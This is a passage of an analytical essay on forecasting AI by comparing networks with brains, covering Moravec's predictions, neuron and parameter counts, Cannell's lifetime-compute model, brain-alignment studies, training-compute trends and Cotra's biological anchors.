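Some of Moravec's predictions came true. He imagined a small robot vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home, fit under the furniture and return to a dock to recharge and empty itself, and shops now sell robots that do all of this. In 1999 he counted about 10,000 mobile robots at work worldwide. By 2025 Amazon alone had a million robots in its warehouses.

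He also expected that by 2010 a robot as big as a person would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In the 1994 version, owners could buy programs that let the first generation cook particular gourmet meals, tune up certain cars or weed a lawn. According to a reader's review of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he had hoped for a general-purpose home robot within ten years. Household robots still fall well short of these forecasts. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators control the robot remotely for chores it hadn't learned.

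Moravec wanted commercial robots to work for six months without a serious mistake, because customers sent back machines that ran well for a month and then fell down the stairs. That standard is very hard to meet in a home, where people move the furniture and every kitchen is different.

The abilities also arrived in a different order than Moravec predicted. Language models can already reason and follow general instructions, which he expected only from the fourth generation of robots, while robots have yet to master the housework he expected from the first. The fastest progress on the hardest problems came from programs that have no body and learn from text, whereas he had said in 1994 that it would come from robotics, by adding one animal-like ability after another. His 1998 comparison of computers to a rising flood was more accurate. The flood covers arithmetic first, then chess and theorem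 proving, and reaches movement and hand–eye coordination last. But he also placed social interaction among the highest peaks, and computers became capable of it early, at least in typed conversation.

By Moravec's estimates, a shortage of computing power can't explain why robots don't yet do the housework he predicted. The first generation needed at most 5,000 MIPS, and the home processor described above has more than 60 times that. He also thought existing robot arms were good enough for manual work. In 1999 he said he would be proved wrong if robots with enough computing power to match the whole human brain still couldn't acquire some skill. Housework doesn't yet meet that test, because he assigned the first generation only the computing power of a lizard. The simplest explanation is that he badly underestimated how much computing and learning ordinary chores require.

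## Counting neurons, synapses and parameters

Another way to compare a machine with a brain is to count the parts of each. In *Deep Learning* (2016), a standard textbook, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville plotted the number of neurons in 20 artificial networks, from the perceptron of 1958 to an image classifier of 2014. They found that networks had doubled in size roughly every 2.4 years since researchers introduced hidden units, which sit between a network's input and its output. Unless new technology allowed faster growth, they expected no network to have as many neurons as the human brain "until at least the 2050s". On their chart, the trend reaches the human brain's number of neurons in 2056.

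The three authors were forecasting size, and they didn't claim that human-level AI would arrive at the same time. But they did connect size with ability. They thought it unsurprising that networks with fewer neurons than a leech had failed at sophisticated problems, and they pointed out that even the large networks of their day were smaller than a frog's nervous system.

### Counting the units in GPT-3

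GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters. The brain has about 570 times as many synapses.

The comparison looks very different in neurons. GPT-3 is a stack of 96 layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part collects information from earlier words, and the feed-forward part processes it with ordinary artificial units. Each layer passes on 12,288 numbers, and its feed-forward part has four times that many units:

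96 layers × (4 × 12,288) = 96 × 49,152 ≈ 4.7 million units

GPT-3 has more units than a honeybee has neurons (about 1 million) but fewer than a frog has (about 16 million). The human brain has about 18,000 times as many neurons as GPT-3 has units. Adding every other weighted sum in the layers, most of them in the attention part, raises GPT-3's total to 10.6 million, still below the frog's.

The gap is much wider in neurons than in synapses because GPT-3 has about 37,000 parameters per unit, while the brain has about 1,200 synapses per neuron. Developers had been adding connections much faster than units. A 2012 image classifier by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, which is on the textbook's chart, had 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. From that network to GPT-3, the number of units doubled about every 2.8 years and the number of parameters about every eight months. GPT-3's unit count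 was therefore close to the textbook's trend, which implies between 3 and 4 million neurons for 2020.

Writers sometimes compare a network's parameters with the brain's neurons instead of its synapses. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a chapter of another textbook, notes that large networks in 2022 had about 10^11 parameters, approximately the number of neurons in the brain. Both figures are right, but the fair comparison is with synapses, and the brain has about 1,000 times as many synapses as those networks had parameters.

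Even the number of units depends on whether copies that share the same weights are counted separately. Krizhevsky's network applies the same filters at thousands of positions in an image, and its developers counted each filter at each position as a separate neuron. GPT-3 applies the same weights to every token it reads. Counting a separate set of units for each of the 2,048 tokens it can read at once gives 9.7 billion, about a ninth of the brain's neurons. Counting copies makes sense for images because the visual cortex has different neurons for different parts of the visual field, but it makes less sense for language because people presumably use many of the same neurons for successive words.

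### Mixture-of-experts models

Many newer models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the usual method, a mixture-of-experts layer, which replaces the feed-forward part with smaller networks called experts. A routing function chooses a few experts for each token. Developers can add parameters this way without adding much computation per token, although such models are harder to run efficiently.

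OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their best models, so an up-to-date count has to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *Kimi K3*, a model card that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. Each of 92 layers has 896 experts with 3,072 units apiece. For each token, the layer uses 16 of these experts, plus two shared experts that are always active. The remaining layer has 33,792 units, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

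all units: 92 × (896 + 2) × 3,072 + 33,792 ≈ 254 million

units used per token: 92 × (16 + 2) × 3,072 + 33,792 ≈ 5.1 million

In total, Kimi K3 has slightly more units than a rat has neurons. But the number it uses for each token is almost the same as GPT-3's. The last column of this table shows when each count would match the brain if it doubled every 2.4 years from July 2026:

| Count | Kimi K3 | Human brain | Brain ÷ Kimi K3 | Year of match |
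|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, against synapses | 2.8 trillion | 100 trillion | 36 | 2039 |
| Parameters used per token, against synapses | 104 billion | 100 trillion | 960 | 2050 |
| All units, against neurons | 254 million | 86 billion | 340 | 2047 |
| Units used per token, against neurons | 5.1 million | 86 billion | 17,000 | 2060 |

The totals are a better guide to how much a model can store than the numbers used per token, which better reflect how much computation it does. The totals seem fairer to compare with all the brain's neurons, because most neurons are also idle at any moment. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, at most about 10% of them fire in a given tenth of a second. Kimi K3 uses 2% of its units for each token.

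Kimi K3 is typical in the share of its parameters that it uses per token. Among the open-weight models listed in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, most of those released since August 2026 with more than 500 billion parameters use between 3% and 6% of their parameters per token. Counting is harder still for some of the newest models, which run the same layers more than once. GLM-5.4 has 78 layers but runs 28 of them twice, so each token goes through 106. Whether those 28 layers count once or twice is a matter of convention.

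### Size and ability come apart

The textbook's trend implies about 20 million neurons for 2026. Kimi K3 has about 13 times that many units in total but, per token, uses only about a quarter as many as the trend implies, so the forecast could still turn out too slow or too fast.

However, size has been a poor guide to ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 1/340 as many units as the brain has neurons. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, on many benchmarks it finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which were among the best models on sale when it was released.

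DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an even clearer example. The design described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 72 million units and uses 1.3 million of them per token. That number is slightly more than the number of neurons in a honeybee and less than a third of GPT-3's number of units. Yet at its highest reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V4-Pro outscores GPT-5.2, a much later model than GPT-3, on standard reasoning tests. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, 110 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, and it can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, but a count of units reflects neither change.

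*DeepSeek-V4* also compares three models under the same test conditions, before the later training that turns them into chatbots:

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Broad exam (MMLU-Pro) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 65.5 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 68.3 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 73.5 | 55.2 |

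V4-Flash is less than half the size of the older V3.2 but scores higher on 17 of the 24 tests. DeepSeek credits better design, data and training. V4-Flash and V4-Pro share a design and nearly the same amount of training data, so comparing them is a better test of the effect of size. V4-Pro, the larger model, does far better on factual knowledge. Its advantage in reasoning is smaller, and after the later training V4-Flash gets comparable results on reasoning tasks if it is given more time to work on them.

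A much larger network existed five years earlier. *Persia* (2021) describes a system for training recommender models, which choose what to show an app's users, and reports scaling it to 100 trillion parameters. That is about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but most parameters in such models are in tables that describe individual users and items. Enlarging these tables would not be expected to enable a model to hold a conversation.

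Someone who trusts size as a measure could reply that current language models still lack important human abilities, such as forming lasting memories, and that a network as large as the brain might have them. That is possible, but depends on what the extra parameters would do.

### Elephants, whales and crows

Counting neurons causes similar trouble with animals. The African elephant's high total comes almost entirely from its cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cerebral cortex, but the elephant has about 45, perhaps because controlling a trunk is demanding.

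| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex, or its counterpart in birds |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | No figure | 37 billion |

In an essay on the scale of the brain, Beren argues that a species' intelligence closely follows its number of neurons. In most mammals, neurons become larger and more spread out as the brain grows. In primates, their density stays about the same, so a large primate brain has many more neurons than another mammal's brain of equal weight. Beren uses this to explain why humans are more intelligent than elephants and whales, which have larger brains.

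The explanation works for elephants if only neurons in the cortex are counted. It works less well for the pilot whale, whose cortex has more than twice as many neurons as ours by a 2014 estimate. The researchers counted neurons in sampled slices of tissue, which also tends to give higher figures for people than other methods do, so the true difference may be smaller. A forecaster who changes which brain region counts whenever an animal doesn't fit is no longer testing whether size predicts ability.

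New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and ravens can choose a tool and save it for a later task. Yet a raven's brain weighs only about 14 grams, roughly 1% of a human brain. Its neurons are packed so densely that its counterpart of the cortex has about as many as the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs nearly four times as much. Neuron count is a better guide than brain weight to what ravens and capuchins can do.

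A count of neurons or units is no basis for ranking different kinds of abilities. A honeybee can fly, find flowers and show other bees where they are. GPT-3, which has more units than the bee has neurons, can do none of this but can write an essay. Size is most informative when the brains or networks share a layout and do similar things, as with closely related primates or DeepSeek's two V4 models.

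### Why a parameter isn't a synapse

Synapses and parameters differ in how much information they hold and how often the system uses them.

A digital weight can be much more precise than a synapse, which is noisy. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each weight. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse could store about 4.7 bits, based on the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus. But neural networks seem to work without much of the extra precision. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights and stores most of the model's weights in that form.

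The brain also stores information in its wiring. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, every unit connects to every input, so only the strengths of the connections can store what the network learns. A neuron in the cortex connects to only a few thousand others, and the brain adds and removes synapses as it learns. Picking one partner from 16 billion neurons takes log₂(16 billion), or about 34 bits, far more than the connection's strength stores. The real figure is lower because neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. Beren adds that synapses can change both quickly and slowly, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs.

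The digital weight's main advantage is that a computer can reuse it. An image network can learn to detect an edge once and apply the same weights across the whole picture, but the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Computers also use their weights more often. Kimi K3 wrote 62 tokens per second at its release, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, which gives:

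Kimi K3: 104 billion parameters per token × 62 tokens per second ≈ 6 × 10^12 uses per second

brain: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 pulses per second = 10^13 to 10^14 uses per second

The brain has 36 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters, but by this rough estimate the total rate at which it uses them is only 1.5 to 15 times as high as Kimi K3's. The rate for Kimi K3 covers a single conversation, and a data centre can apply the same weights to many conversations at once.

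These differences don't give us an agreed number of parameters per synapse. People who compare networks with single brain regions also have to choose a number.

### Why a unit isn't a neuron

David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to imitate one cortical neuron, a pyramidal cell from a rat. The network had 128 units in each layer, or 896 in total, which gives a rough estimate of how many artificial units correspond to one biological neuron.

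If every neuron were equivalent to 896 units, the brain would equal about 8 × 10^13 units. Kimi K3's 254 million units would equal about 280,000 neurons, roughly as many as an ant has. Matching the brain would take almost ten additional doublings, which at the textbook's rate would move the date from 2056 to about 2080. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville had warned that biological neurons might compute more complicated functions than artificial ones.

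But 896 is only the size of one successful imitation, and if imitation is the test, one artificial unit would also be equivalent to many neurons. A unit in GPT-3 multiplies 12,288 numbers by their weights and adds up the results almost exactly. A single neuron is too noisy to do that, so it would probably take a large group of neurons to reproduce the sum with the same precision.

A neuron's complexity may also matter less for learning than for computation. Beren supposes that each neuron has five adjustable properties, such as how much input it needs before it fires. These would add little to a typical pyramidal cell's 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. The receptor behind much of the complexity that Beniaguev and colleagues found is common to many cortical neurons, so it makes each one harder to simulate but probably doesn't let the brain store much more knowledge. Comparing parameters with synapses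 is therefore more useful for forecasting what a network can learn than comparing units with neurons, even though we don't know how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse.

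## Comparing neural networks with single brain regions

A forecast that compares a machine with the whole brain is hard to check until someone builds a network on that scale, but a comparison with one brain region can be checked sooner. If a network already does roughly what the region does, a forecaster can find out how much computation it needed and estimate what the rest of the brain would take at the same rate. Moravec did this with the retina, using hand-coded vision programs. Forecasters can now compare trained networks that recognise objects with the visual cortex, and those that write fluent text with the language areas.

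### Primary visual cortex and CoAtNet-7

In *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, Gunnar Zarncke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, compared the primary visual cortex with the image-classification network CoAtNet-7. The primary visual cortex is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Zarncke assumed that networks like CoAtNet-7 recognise images about as well as people do.

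| | Primary visual cortex | CoAtNet-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 280 million neurons | 2.5 billion parameters |
| Power | 0.18 watts | 13 watts, at ten images a second |
| Computation per image | Unknown | 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP |
| Computation for training | Unknown | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |

The whole brain has about 307 times as many neurons as this region (86 billion ÷ 280 million), so Zarncke multiplied the network's figures by 307:

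running: 307 × 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image × 10 images per second ≈ 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

training: 307 × 2 × 10^23 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The speed is eight times Carlsmith's central estimate and well within his range. Zarncke also spread the training over 18 years of life and got 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but his formula gives about 1.1 × 10^17.

Scaling by neurons makes the brain look more powerful than it otherwise would, because four-fifths of its neurons are in the cerebellum. The choice of region matters even more. Zarncke left out the later visual areas, which do much of the work of recognising objects, to keep his estimate conservative, since matching the network to a smaller region gives a higher figure for the whole brain. Using the shares of grey matter given earlier, 1.5% for the primary area and 22.9% for all the visual areas, the same network gives very different results:

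| Region compared with CoAtNet-7 | Scaled by | Brain ÷ region | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | Neurons | 307 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Primary visual cortex | Grey matter | 67 | 1.7 × 10^15 |
| All visual areas | Grey matter | 4.4 | 1.1 × 10^14 |

The lowest figure is almost the same as Moravec's, and the highest is about 70 times larger.

Zarncke himself pointed out a more basic problem, which was that no existing program did the brain region's whole job. CoAtNet-7 labels still pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, or about a quarter of a million pixels, while the eye has 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light. The visual system also combines glimpses from successive eye movements and works out depth and motion. Zarncke noticed this problem only after collecting most of his data.

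The vision scientist Kate Storrs said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020) that a network that learns only to name objects doesn't need to develop the robust kind of vision that the brain has. But she added that human vision is less rich than it seems, because we don't see sharply or in colour at the edges of our view. The number of rods therefore exaggerates the gap between networks and human vision, especially as only about a million fibres carry signals out of the eye. Storrs thought it was possible to estimate the computation needed for the useful work of the primary visual cortex to within a couple of orders of magnitude.

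### Cannell's model of lifetime training

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a single scale for brains, brain regions and artificial networks. He argued that the ability of the best systems is roughly proportional to the computation they have used for learning:

P = C × T

Here *C* is the number of operations in each step and *T* is the number of steps. For an artificial network, *P* is its training compute. For a brain, *P* covers the years when the animal is growing up. Open Philanthropy's 2020 report on biological anchors uses a similar total, called the lifetime anchor. Cannell's rule applies only to systems that learn efficiently and have enough memory for the amount of data they receive.

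To calculate the human total, Cannell started from about 2 × 10^14 synapses that each pass on roughly one pulse per second, or on the order of 10^14 operations per second. He counted this as 10^16 FLOP/s, because ordinary artificial networks do the arithmetic for every connection at every step, even when a connection carries no signal. He then multiplied by 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years, and scaled the result down for smaller brains and single regions:

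human brain: 10^16 × 10^9 = 10^25 FLOP

human language cortex: 10^25 × 1/10 = 10^24 FLOP

owl monkey's visual cortex: 10^25 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10^21 FLOP

The three fractions for the owl monkey are its brain's capacity relative to ours, the time it takes to mature relative to us, and the visual cortex's share of its brain. These are some of Cannell's results:

| System | Lifetime or training compute (FLOP) |
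|---|---|
| Honeybee brain | 10^17 |
| CLIP, a vision model from OpenAI | 10^21 |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10^21 |
| Cat brain | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven brain | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a network that plays the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind | 6 × 10^23 |
| Human language cortex | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

Cannell thought that adjacent entries in this table had similar abilities. He placed CLIP somewhere between an owl monkey's visual cortex and a human's, and considered language models close in ability to the human language areas.

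How the brains compare with the networks depends heavily on the step from 10^14 to 10^16. If we count one operation per pulse, as Carlsmith does in his low estimate, the whole human brain needs only 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3. The choice of network matters about as much. CLIP took 1/200 as much compute to train as CoAtNet-7, so if Zarncke had used CLIP, his training total for the whole brain would have been 3 × 10^23 FLOP rather than 6 × 10^25.

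Cannell's total also leaves out how much experience a system needs. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan studied networks that learn from images without labels. He estimated that they would need several orders of magnitude more visual experience than a human lifetime provides to recognise objects as well as people do. A network could therefore match a brain region in ability and computation while learning much less efficiently from images.

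### Objections to the ranking

The problem Zarncke raised, that a brain region does more than the task on which a network is compared with it, also applies to Cannell's comparisons. Cannell replied that classifying objects seems to involve about 10% of the neurons used for vision, and that networks' progress on other visual tasks has tended to follow their progress on classification. He said that the abilities language models lacked in 2022, such as long-term memory and general reasoning, depend in people on regions other than the language areas, including the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. This is a fair defence of comparing the models with the language areas, but it also means that success in matching those areas is little evidence of how hard the other regions will be to match.

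Another objection is that nobody has an objective way to rank animals by intelligence. Cannell accepted that some pairs, such as a dolphin and a crow, are hard to order, but thought everyone would agree on large differences, such as between the roundworm *C. elegans* and a human. His scale runs from 10^11 for the roundworm to 10^25 for the human, so small disagreements hardly affect the overall pattern.

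However, almost any measure of brain size would produce that pattern. Cannell's synapse figures alone put his six whole brains in the same order as his totals do: roundworm, honeybee, lizard, cat, raven and human. The animal comparison is therefore no reason to multiply by the length of training. Artificial networks provide better evidence for doing so. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but its training used about twice as much computation, and it performs better.

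Cannell might also have picked examples that fit his claim. He said that he chose them "semi-randomly", before doing any calculations, and that hundreds more would give essentially the same result. He didn't publish those other examples, and he added VPT after a reader's comment.

The long-finned pilot whale, which isn't in Cannell's table, is a difficult case for his formula. By the estimate he used, its cortex has about twice as many neurons as ours, and he said it matures about 50% faster. If each of its neurons has as many synapses as ours, the formula gives the whale about the same total as a human, or slightly more. Cannell replied that the open ocean offers little to learn from and few chances to use tools. He also argued that language lets people learn from earlier generations' experience to an extent no other animal can. Both explanations are plausible, but they concern the quality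 of what an animal learns from, which his formula doesn't measure.

### Predicting activity in the language areas

Cannell also relied on evidence from brain recordings. In a typical experiment, volunteers listen to a story or read sentences in a scanner, and a language model processes the same text. Researchers record the numbers the model computes for each word or sentence, then fit a weighted sum of those numbers to the activity in each small part of the brain. They then test how well the weighted sum predicts brain activity for text they didn't use in the fitting.

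Brain scans are noisy, so researchers usually report the share of "explainable" variation that a model predicts, which excludes variation due to noise. For instance, if noise limits the best possible correlation to 0.4, a model that reaches 0.4 scores 100%.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared many language models in this way. The best ones predicted close to 100% of the explainable variation in brain scans and in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

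*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also describes an experiment on 18 language models. Researchers searched the models for units that respond especially to language, using a test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas in people. Switching off these units damaged the models' language abilities far more than switching off random units. These units also resembled the human language network more closely than random units did.

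Larger language models don't always predict brain activity better. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes several studies in which larger models did better, including one where the score rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling added about the same amount. But *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports no consistent gain from models with about 7 billion parameters to models with 13 or 14 billion. In that study, 112 people listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French.

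Vision research shows more clearly why comparisons between networks and single brain regions need caution. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) tested more than 600 networks against data from primates. With more computation, the networks' behaviour kept getting closer to the primates', while their match to brain activity levelled off. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that many quite different vision models predict brain activity about equally well. It proposes a stricter test, in which a model of one region must also reproduce that region's pattern of similarities to other regions.

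These results show that a high prediction score is weak evidence of equal ability. One of the highest-scoring models in Schrimpf's study was a version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019 whose text often drifted off topic. If GPT-2 could score close to the maximum, we can't use the test to determine when a model has matched human language ability.

The reason for the match is also uncertain. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) explains that some researchers regard it as a side effect of brains and networks learning very general features from similar material. Cannell's view is close to this, since he expects systems that learn from similar data to develop similar circuits. This explanation would support his claim that networks and brain regions are comparable, but it wouldn't show how much computation either needs.

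### Training runs above 10^25 FLOP

Training runs passed Cannell's figure for the human brain within a year of his forecast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch says the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported the highest estimate so far, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra.

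| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Cannell's figure for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 94 |

Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training runs have grown more slowly since GPT-4, with compute rising 45-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, or about threefold a year.

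Some of these figures are very uncertain. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch gives each estimate a 90% range extending by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, depending on the evidence. Even if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were 31 times too high, the true figure would be 3 × 10^25, still above Cannell's figure for the brain. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no estimate, including many of the newest. For some others, Epoch inferred the computation from benchmark scores. Those models can't be used to test whether computation predicts ability, because Epoch assumed that it does when making the estimates.

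Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The largest models may be exceptions, since he said only "most". Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guessed that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models took more than 10^26 FLOP.

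Other models show that training compute is a poor guide to ability across different developers and years. Grok 4 learned from more data in pretraining than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more striking case. With 49 billion parameters per token, 33 trillion training tokens and six FLOP per parameter per token, its pretraining took:

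6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

This is about half of GPT-4's total. By Cannell's formula, V4-Pro should be less capable than GPT-4, but it outscores even GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests. The estimate leaves out training after pretraining, which would have to be enormous to explain such a large difference.

Cannell could answer that his rule is about the best systems of their time, and that GPT-4 used its computation less efficiently. He allowed for new methods, but argued that a lack of them rarely holds the field back, because testing ideas takes far more resources than having them. Transformer gives this some support, reporting that AI companies use a great deal of computation on experiments to find the best training methods. But Cannell forecast AGI using the computation in a model's final training run, which leaves out those experiments.

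### Cannell's dates

In 2022, Cannell extrapolated the growth in training compute to forecast when it would reach the totals for different brains. Part of the forecast covered years that had already passed by then.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI about as capable as a raven | 2016–2024 | No agreed test |
| Human-level language | 2024, give or take three years | Largely correct by 2025 |
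| Human-level vision | 2024, give or take three years | Not yet |
| AI about as capable as a human | 2026–2032 | Disputed |
| AGI, with a 75% chance | By 2032 | Not yet due |

The language forecast was largely accurate. In 2025, GPT-4.5 passed a three-party Turing test, and GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the ten-ability scale.

Vision is further behind. GPT-5 scored low on visual processing, and the leading models make errors on Humanity's First Exam. Cannell's method gives about 10^24 FLOP for the human visual cortex, a tenth of the brain's total. If just 1% of GPT-6 Astra's training compute went to images, that would already be nine times the estimate for the visual cortex. The forecast has another year to come true, but training compute no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

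Nobody can score the raven forecast fairly. Cannell's best example was VPT, which learned to play Minecraft from about eight years' worth of video of people playing, followed by practice with rewards. It could make diamond tools, and he placed it somewhere between a cat and a raven. When a reader questioned whether AI had reached those animals' level, Cannell answered that hardly anyone was funding serious attempts to reproduce an animal's abilities. By 2024 language models could solve many written problems that ravens can't, but no robot could find food, avoid predators and raise young in the wild.

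The period in which human-level AI was forecast to arrive has just begun. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra probably marks the beginning of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*), but this claim is disputed.

Cannell expected human-level AI to arrive between the time when the first training runs matched his estimate of the brain's lifetime computation and the time when most large runs had passed it. The first run reached that total in 2023, three years earlier than he expected, and dozens more had done so by mid-2025. Yet in October 2025 the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Human-level AI may still arrive by 2032, but matching his estimate was not enough to produce it.

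## Forecasts from the computation needed for training

Cannell's total for the human brain resembles the lowest of six estimates Ajeya Cotra made two years earlier. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written while she worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with enormous economic effects, and when somebody would be able to pay for it. Her model's median date was in the early 2050s.

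Her target was transformative AI (TAI), whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this more precisely as a tenfold increase in economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%, so that the economy would double in under three years instead of about 23. She pictured AI causing this growth either by taking over a wide range of jobs or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering. In both cases, she thought, it would have to learn unfamiliar work about as efficiently as people do.

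### From the brain's speed to a training run

Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. She expected a transformative model to need about ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP/s, to allow for the limits of engineers' designs in 2020. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she estimated that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, or 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. She then estimated the cost of training with a formula:

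training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

- F is the model's computation per "subjective second", the amount of work a person would get through in one second. For reading, that is about three tokens.
- H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well or badly.
- P is the number of parameters, and K × P^0.8 is the number of examples the model must learn from, each of length H. Cotra based this part on experiments with existing networks. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

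She worked through a small case, a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She gave it 3 billion parameters, a speed between those of a bee's brain and a mouse's, and a horizon of one hour:

examples: 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10

training: 10^11 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 2020 prices this would have cost about $200 million, which Cotra thought was why nobody had done it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about the amount of computation she estimated, but three years later the best model still scored only 0.5% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra, which learns these games in fewer moves than people do, took nearly 50 times as much computation to train as Cotra estimated. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI trained Astra to do far more than play games and nobody has built the specialised model she described.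 Still, her estimate was within two orders of magnitude, though she had very little evidence to base it on.

### The six anchors

Cotra was so unsure of the transformative model's horizon that she split the neural-network estimate into three. She added three estimates based on other biological quantities and gave each of the six a probability of being roughly right. All the figures assume the methods of 2020.

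| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of a growing brain | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
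| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all our ancestors' nervous systems did | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No figure | 10% |

The medium-horizon figure corresponds to about 10^14 examples of nine hours each:

10^16 FLOP per second × 3.2 × 10^4 seconds × 10^14 examples ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

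Cotra considered the long horizon the default. People can learn new skills quickly because evolution selected for that ability, with feedback only once per generation, after months or years. If engineers have to find the same ability by trial and error, each trial may take as long. But she listed several possible shortcuts. Human supervisors can reward behaviour that will be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned over minutes may also carry over to longer tasks. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected these shortcuts to reduce the problem substantially but not eliminate it.

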